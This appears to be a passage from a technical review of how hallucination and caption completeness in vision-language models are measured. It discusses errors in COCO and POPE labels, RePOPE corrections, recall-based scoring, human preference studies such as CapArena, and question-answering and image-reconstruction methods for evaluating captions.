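Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that the automatic judge isn't the only cause of the disagreement. When people checked the MMHal-Bench answers, they found hallucinations in 52.1% of those from each of three models, RLHF-V, Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA 1.5. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with a false object was 12.2% for RLHF-V, 43.8% for Qwen-VL-Chat and 46.3% for LLaVA 1.5. Evidently, a model can come to hallucinate much less in long descriptions and still make as many mistakes as other models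 on specific questions.

In Apple's experiments, masking the image had the opposite effect to RLHF-V. The run with the highest recall (77.46), in which the model wrote the rejected answers from scratch, scored only 2.25 on MMHalBench-V. Standard BDHS with the same amount of masking had slightly lower recall (76.10) but scored 2.68 on MMHalBench-V. The two runs had nearly the same POPE scores, 88.61 and 88.80.

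One possible reason is that answers written from scratch differ from the chosen ones in almost every way, including style and length, so the model could learn to write fuller descriptions without learning which details are false. Each extra detail may raise recall by naming another COCO object, but a single false detail makes the whole answer count as a hallucination on MMHalBench-V.

Another possibility is that the training makes the model worse at answering questions with a false premise. Training on rejected answers that mention blur discourages the model from writing that it can't make something out, and may also make it less likely to say that an object mentioned in the question isn't in the image. The low MMHalBench-V scores of the noisy-image runs fit this explanation. Scores for each question type would help distinguish these explanations, but Apple reports only the average.

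RLOO raised POPE from 86.40 to 87.17 while recall fell to 64.57. The POPE gain could be chance, since the 95% interval around a single score is roughly ±0.9 points. PPO also raised POPE and lowered recall, but its POPE gain was larger and its recall loss smaller. The simplest hypothesis is that both models still recognised the objects but mentioned fewer of them. POPE scores would not reflect this because the benchmark uses direct questions about each object. Asking the tuned models about the objects missing from their captions would test this hypothesis.

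### Errors in the benchmarks

Amirloo and colleagues audited the benchmarks after noticing that most of their POPE scores levelled off between 86% and 88%. They reviewed 100 answers that POPE had marked wrong and found that the label was incorrect or disputable in about 20% of cases. Some labels were disputable because people in different countries distinguish cars from trucks differently. They reviewed only answers marked wrong, so they couldn't find cases where the model agreed with an incorrect label.

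On MMHal-Bench, they disagreed with 21 of the text-only judge's 96 judgements when comparing two models. In one case, the model was asked how many people were in the image and correctly answered that there were four: a man, a woman and two children. The reference answer said only that there were four people, and the judge treated the extra detail as a hallucination and gave the answer 1 point. In another case, the model invented a side view of a backpack, and the judge missed the error and gave the answer 4 points.

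This looks worse than the 94% agreement between GPT-4 and people that Sun and colleagues found. But they tested the judge on two weak models, and GPT-4 found hallucinations in 84% of one model's answers and 61% of the other's. A judge that called every answer a hallucination would have agreed with people roughly 70% of the time. The Apple group concentrated on answers that separated two models, which are probably harder to judge. Yu and colleagues also found the text-only judge unreliable.

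Amirloo and colleagues found that MMHalBench-V reflected real hallucinations better than the original version, but they give no agreement rate for the new judge. Scores on the two versions still have a correlation of 0.80 across the 27 tuned models.

Their evidence against CHAIR and Object HalBench is one caption for each, in which the benchmark detected some false objects and missed others. They conclude that a better score may partly reflect which kinds of hallucination the benchmark can detect. Two captions are too few to show how often such errors happen.

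### POPE with corrected labels

Neuhaus and Hein relabelled all 500 POPE photographs, with two people agreeing on each label. Of the questions with an official answer of "yes", 9.3% were wrong because the object was absent, and 13.8% were ambiguous. The errors included a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli. Of the questions with an official answer of "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. RePOPE, the revised version, corrects the wrong answers and drops the ambiguous questions.

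Given these rates, a person who always answered correctly would score between about 85% and 94% on the original POPE. The lower figure, (76.9 + 94.0) / 2, assumes that every ambiguous label goes against that person, and the higher figure assumes that every one goes in their favour. An even split gives 90%. The plateau in Apple's results is therefore close to the highest score that correct answers can get. A model could score above that limit only by sharing some of the annotators' mistakes.

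Models share some of COCO's labelling errors. On the random questions, Ovis2-4B wrongly affirmed 24 objects according to the original labels and 49 according to RePOPE. The increase comes from absent objects that COCO labels as present and the model also affirmed. People and models may both mistake similar-looking objects for these, or the model may have learned COCO's labelling habits in training.

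The corrections also change the rankings. Of 17 open models, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth by F1, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The 26B model answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and the 78B model to 44%. Because so many of its "yes" labels are wrong, the original POPE gives higher scores to models that say "yes" too readily. Preference tuning could raise both POPE scores and recall by making a model more likely to say that an object is present.

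Average accuracy for the 17 models was 87–91% on POPE and 88–95% on RePOPE. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models get over 90% of both present and absent objects right, so even the corrected benchmark is close to saturation. They recommend adding tests with harder absent objects, such as DASH-B.

Newer systems have even less room to improve. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a single view of an image is enough to answer a question. After one view, it gave apparently wrong answers to 234 POPE questions. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of those answers were correct and 41 concerned ambiguous objects, leaving 56 clear errors. Its accuracy on all the questions it answered after one view was 98.0%. Those were presumably the easier questions, but for them the original POPE now measures labeling mistakes more than the system's mistakes.

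### When recall adds to POPE

Recall is most useful when models have nearly the same POPE score. Twelve of Apple's tuned models score between 88.0 and 88.9 on POPE, a range too narrow to rank them. Their recall runs from 69.4 to 75.6, a difference of 59 objects, so their captions clearly differ in how many of the objects they mention, even though their yes/no answers are about equally good.

Caption recall is also useful when a model has trained on yes/no questions. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds about 160,000 question–answer pairs from COCO photographs and its 80 categories, trains models on them and tests the models on POPE. The paper interprets higher accuracy as less hallucination. That may be right for yes/no answers, but practice with the format could improve those answers without changing how the model describes a scene.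 Measuring recall and object precision on the same captions would show whether the improvement carries over to captioning.

When POPE and recall rise together, as they do with POVID and BDHS, the second score adds little evidence of better grounding. Both use COCO photographs and the same 80 categories, and both depend on COCO's labels, including some of its errors. A model that has learned which objects COCO labels, or has become more likely to report them, could improve on both without using the image more closely. Independent evidence has to come from tests with other photographs and a wider range of objects, such as AMBER's coverage and hallucination scores. MMHalBench-V also uses other photographs, and the standard BDHS model did no better on it than its base model.

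## Checks against human labels and human preferences

COCO recall depends on the assumptions that the labels list what is in each photograph and that a description is better if it names more of the labelled objects. Both are only roughly true. Re-annotators have found many missing labels and some wrong ones. The people who captioned the COCO photographs named only about 61% of the labelled objects, and readers disagree about how much a description should include.

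### Missing and wrong labels

For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues re-annotated all 5,000 photographs in COCO's 2017 validation set. Paid workers marked every possible example of each category and drew a box around each one, and at least 11 people then voted on the category of each box. The number of labeled objects rose by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Experts who reviewed 600 of the photographs found that the original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects and the new labels missed 6.1%.

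Many of the added objects are extra examples in crowded scenes. The number of labeled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039, and the number of books from 1,161 to 3,218. *TIDE* (2020) notes that COCO's rules let annotators outline a few members of a crowd and mark the rest as a group, which explains part of the increase. Many of the other added objects are small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose category was clear, the number of missing objects fell from 16,219 to 2,685.

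COCO recall counts each category once per photograph, so missing labels affect it only when a category has no label at all. Estimates of how often that happens vary widely. COCO's developers estimated in 2014 that their workers caught over 99% of categories, but *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) cites a figure of 83% from the same paper. Neuhaus and Hein, who relabelled the photographs in POPE, found that 0.3% of randomly chosen "absent" categories were present. With about 76 unlabelled categories per photograph, that works out to one missing category in every four or five photographs. The 0.3% figure is based on only four or five such cases, so the true rate could easily be half or double.

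Missing and wrong labels affect the scores differently. Suppose a photograph shows a man, a kite and a dog, and a caption correctly names all three.

| Labels | Recall | Share of mentions counted as false |
|---|---|---|
| Person, kite, dog (correct) | 100% | 0% |
| Person, kite (dog missing) | 100% | 33% |
| Person, umbrella, dog (kite mislabelled) | 67% | 33% |

A missing label makes a correct mention of an object count as a hallucination but doesn't lower recall. A wrong label also raises the hallucination rate, and it limits recall because a correct caption can't match it. Neuhaus and Hein give a real example of a mislabelled kite.

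Adding the missing labels would probably lower recall, because objects that annotators overlooked are often hard for models too. If a model names $c$ of the $l$ labelled objects and $v$ of the $u$ overlooked ones, completing the labels changes its recall from

$$\frac{c}{l} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{c+v}{l+u}$$

which is lower whenever the model names a smaller share of the overlooked objects than of the labelled ones. Something similar happened with object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of describing them. The average recall of one detector, Grounding DINO, fell from 70.5% to 63.7% when Penquitt and colleagues scored it against the new labels. The ranking of the detectors hardly changed.

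Wrong and doubtful labels limit recall to well below 100%. Given the error rates that Neuhaus and Hein found among POPE's "present" labels, a person who named every object actually present would have a recall of between 77% and 91%, depending on how ambiguous cases are counted. Untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B is already in that range, with a recall of 80.5% in Lee's tests, although the two studies used somewhat different photographs and labels.

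Faulty labels can also account for many of a model's apparent misses. When Neuhaus and Hein asked a LLaVA-NeXT model directly about 1,500 labelled objects, it failed to confirm 182. Under the corrected labels, it had about 65 misses, so at least 117 of the original misses, nearly two thirds, came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

Labels are less reliable for some categories than for others. In the re-annotation by Penquitt and colleagues, the number of televisions fell from 288 to 172 and the number of hot dogs from 127 to 54, partly because too few voters agreed on the category. Even careful voting is affected by how the question is asked. For kitchen objects, suggesting a category to the voters raised its share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points, though a later correction reduced this increase to 7.2 points.

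### Small objects

A correctly labeled object can still be barely visible. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) measures how often models find targets of different sizes in controlled images. The rate rises gradually with target size, and the size at which a model finds half of the targets varies a good deal between models. This size is about 1.3 visual tokens wide for Gemini 2.5 and about a third of a token for Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 find half of the targets at or near the smallest sizes tested. Adding clutter to the images makes little difference.

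For older models, *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models via Directed Scene Graph for Comprehensive Image Captioning* (2024) reports that all nine it compared tended to choose inaccurate descriptions of objects covering less than 2% of the image.

In these tests, the model answers questions about particular targets, so the results don't show caption recall by object size. That recall is easy to calculate from COCO's object outlines, and it would help explain a low score. A model that omits mostly tiny objects may not have detected them, while one that also omits large objects more likely treated the large ones as unimportant.

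### What people leave out

*Cap2Det* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared COCO's human captions with its object outlines. It used a list of 413 words to search for the 80 categories in the five captions of each of the 5,000 validation photographs. The captions named 60.6% of the labelled categories, and 81.1% of the categories they named were among the labels.

One of their examples shows a man making pizza in a kitchen. The photograph has eleven labels: person, dining table, oven, bottle, bowl, broccoli, carrot, cup, knife, sink and spoon. The five captions together mention only the person, dining table and oven, for a recall of 27%. They also mention the pizza, which isn't labelled. The caption writers presumably saw the bowls but didn't think them worth mentioning.

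CHAIR's label list also includes objects from the human captions. For every 100 outlined categories, the captions name about 61, plus 14 that are not outlined. Adding those 14 to the labels raises the captions' recall from about 61% to 75/114, or about 65%. The untuned LLaVA 1.6-7B in the Apple study has a recall of 68.1%, so it names about as large a share of the labelled objects as five people do between them.

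The human captions' recall shows that a sensible description can score far below 100%, and that a model with higher recall isn't necessarily better than people at recognizing what is in an image. It isn't an upper limit for human descriptions in general, because the caption writers had instructions to leave out unimportant details. People asked for a thorough description would name more.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues also trained a text-only program to predict which objects were in a photograph from its captions alone. For the kitchen, the program listed eight of the eleven labelled objects (73% recall), including the bottle, cup, spoon and knife, along with three wrong ones. Over the whole validation set, its recall was about 62% and its precision 92%. Evidently, a program can often predict objects that the captions don't mention.

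Size is only one of the things that affect which objects people mention. According to *Subjects and Their Objects* (2016), COCO's human captions include 80% of the objects that a person in the photograph is interacting with. *Measuring and Predicting Tag Importance for Image Retrieval* (2016) gives the example of a dog that people mention more often than a larger, better-placed sofa. COCO recall gives a caption equal credit for mentioning either object.

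Chen and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids rewarding longer lists. For each word, they would compare a captioning system's precision with that of people at the recall the human captions reach. A model would then gain nothing by mentioning sofas more often than people do. However, the target comes from short captions, and someone who asks for every detail may want objects that those captions leave out.

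Even long human descriptions leave out many details. *DetailMaster* (2025) compared two sets of these descriptions with a fuller list of details for the same images. The descriptions lacked 63% of the attributes of the main people and objects, 68% of the relationships and 93% of the locations.

### Beyond the 80 categories

COCO recall credits a caption only for mentioning objects in the image that belong to COCO's categories. "A man hands a woman a red cup" and "A woman throws a blue cup at a man" therefore get the same credit, for a person and a cup. A caption gets no extra credit for stating the number of people or the writing on the cup, or for mentioning the guitar in the corner, since guitars aren't a COCO category.

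OpenCHAIR covers a wider range of objects, but it measures hallucination, not recall. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023) built it for *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* by having a language model write COCO-style captions with more varied objects. An image generator turned these captions into about 5,000 pictures, and the group removed the 3% that didn't match their captions or were of poor quality. To score a model, a program extracts the objects from the model's caption, and a language model uses the original caption to judge whether each one should be in the picture.

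The benchmark covers about 2,400 object types, over half of which appear at most three times. In one example, a captioning model named scissors, a pencil, a spool, thread and a mat, but CHAIR checked only the scissors. In another, CHAIR accepted "duck" for a goose because its synonym list puts both under "bird".

Ben-Kish and colleagues then checked more than 400 decisions from each benchmark by hand. Most named objects are present, so they averaged the accuracy for present objects and the accuracy for absent ones. The average was 93–95% for OpenCHAIR and 77–90% for CHAIR, depending on the captioning model. A finer vocabulary therefore doesn't have to make the scoring less reliable.

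OpenCHAIR's captions would make a poor list of objects for measuring recall, because they contain only what the language model happened to write, and the images generated from them may show other objects. A full description can then name objects that are in the image but are counted as hallucinations.

### What readers want

Readers differ in how they weigh omissions against mistakes, as did the visually impaired people in a 2017 study by MacLeod and colleagues that Rohrbach and colleagues cite. At the time, captioning systems usually wrote about a sentence, and preferences may differ for whole paragraphs.

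No single level of recall suits every reader, because readers weigh false objects against correct ones differently. If a false object harms a reader three times as much as a correct one helps, captions should name only objects that are more than 75% likely to be present. For a reader with the opposite priorities, the threshold is 25%, so captions should have higher recall and more hallucinations, even though the model recognises the same things.

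The largest set of votes on long descriptions comes from Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*. They first asked people to score captions from 1 to 5, but the scores were too inconsistent, so they switched to asking which of two captions was better. They collected 6,522 votes on descriptions by 14 models and by people. They told voters to judge captions on precision and coverage of key information, penalize hallucinations strictly, and count a much longer caption as worse when the two were similar in quality.

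Leading models such as GPT-4o matched or beat the human descriptions, partly because people sometimes overlooked details. Two annotators agreed on 78% of 400 sampled pairs, and most disagreements were about which parts of the image to emphasise. The annotators were graduate students in language technology without visual impairments, so their votes can't establish what blind readers want.

Voters in *MONET* (2026) ranked longer model captions above shorter ones, although their instructions warned that long captions may contain invented details. The captions came from different models, so the preference may reflect accuracy as well as length.

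### Object scores and human ratings

A direct test would compare COCO recall with people's ratings of the same captions. The votes in *CapArena* don't allow this because its photographs come from another dataset and lack COCO's labels. The closest evidence is in *GroundCap* (2025), which tests captions that link words to objects in the image and compares the precision, recall and F1 of those objects with human ratings. F1 was almost useless for predicting the ratings, with a correlation of 0.03 for the overall rating and 0.04 for the rating for objects.

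That result doesn't apply directly to COCO recall. The object scores in *GroundCap* also depend on the links, and correlations tend to be low when the captions are of similar quality. All seven metrics compared had correlations between -0.2 and 0.2. DCScore, the statement-based metric from Ye and colleagues, did much better on detailed captions.

Human ratings are noisy too. *VELA* (2025) compares each of six people's ratings of long captions with the ratings already in its dataset, using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when two sets of ratings rank the captions in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The average tau was 0.49–0.55 for descriptiveness and 0.41–0.51 for relevance to the image. An automatic metric that reaches similar values may agree with the reference ratings about as well as another person would.

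*CapArena* found that some metrics agreed reasonably well with human votes on individual pairs of captions but consistently favoured certain models, which distorted the ranking of models. A language model given the image and a human reference caption agreed best with the votes. An automatic benchmark using such a judge had a 94.3% correlation with the human ranking.

### Questions about the caption

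Another way to test completeness is to see what a reader can learn from the caption alone. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image, covering colours, positions, actions, text and many other details. A text-only language model answers them using only the caption.

Yang and colleagues removed questions that a language model could answer too often without any caption. COCO recall has no such safeguard against guessing. The filter doesn't prevent all guessing, though, because when a caption mentions a table, the language model may infer a chair that the caption doesn't mention.

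Most questions also have the option "cannot answer from the caption". If $K$ is the number of other options, the scores are

$$\text{correct: } 1 \qquad \text{wrong: } 0 \qquad \text{cannot answer: } \frac{1}{K} + 0.05$$

With four options, a caption that omits the relevant detail scores 0.30 and one that leads to a wrong answer scores 0, so an omission lowers the score less than an error does.

Strong closed models scored 9–16% lower when the questions had to be answered from their captions instead of the image, and open models scored 11–32% lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were about 1% apart on ordinary image questions but up to 32% apart on this test, so a model can evidently recognise much more than it writes down. After filtering, 95–100% of the questions in each subject area were correct, but this doesn't show whether readers prefer the captions with higher scores.

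### Rebuilding the image

In *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave each caption to an image generator and tested whether the new picture could replace the original. The caption's score was a second model's accuracy in answering questions about the new picture.

Average accuracy fell from 52.3% with the original images to 38.8% with images generated from captions by LLaVA 1.6-7B, the same type of model that the Apple group tuned. It fell much less on a general test (from 84.0% to 74.7%) than on reading text (from 68.5% to 23.8%). Some of the loss comes from the image generator. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the most detailed of three captions in 84% of cases, but much of the extra detail disappeared in the generated images.

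A generator can also hide omissions. If a caption mentions a dining table but not the chairs, the generator will probably draw chairs anyway, and the caption gets credit for them.

The two approaches can disagree. When Tang and colleagues compared LLaVA 1.6-7B with BLIP, an older model, BLIP scored slightly higher on *CaptionQA* (59.6 against 58.2) but much lower on a compact version of the reconstruction test (48.6 against 59.8). Human ratings could help decide which result to trust, but Tang and colleagues say that agreement with people still needs separate validation.

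Related methods have had some human checks. In *ScaleCap* (2025), 25 volunteers ranked images generated from three systems' captions by how closely they resembled 50 originals, so they judged the images rather than the captions. *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) directly compares its metric's scores with human judgments of captions. On one set of expert judgments, the metric's Kendall's tau was about 0.01 higher than an earlier metric's, but the captions were short, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold for detailed descriptions.
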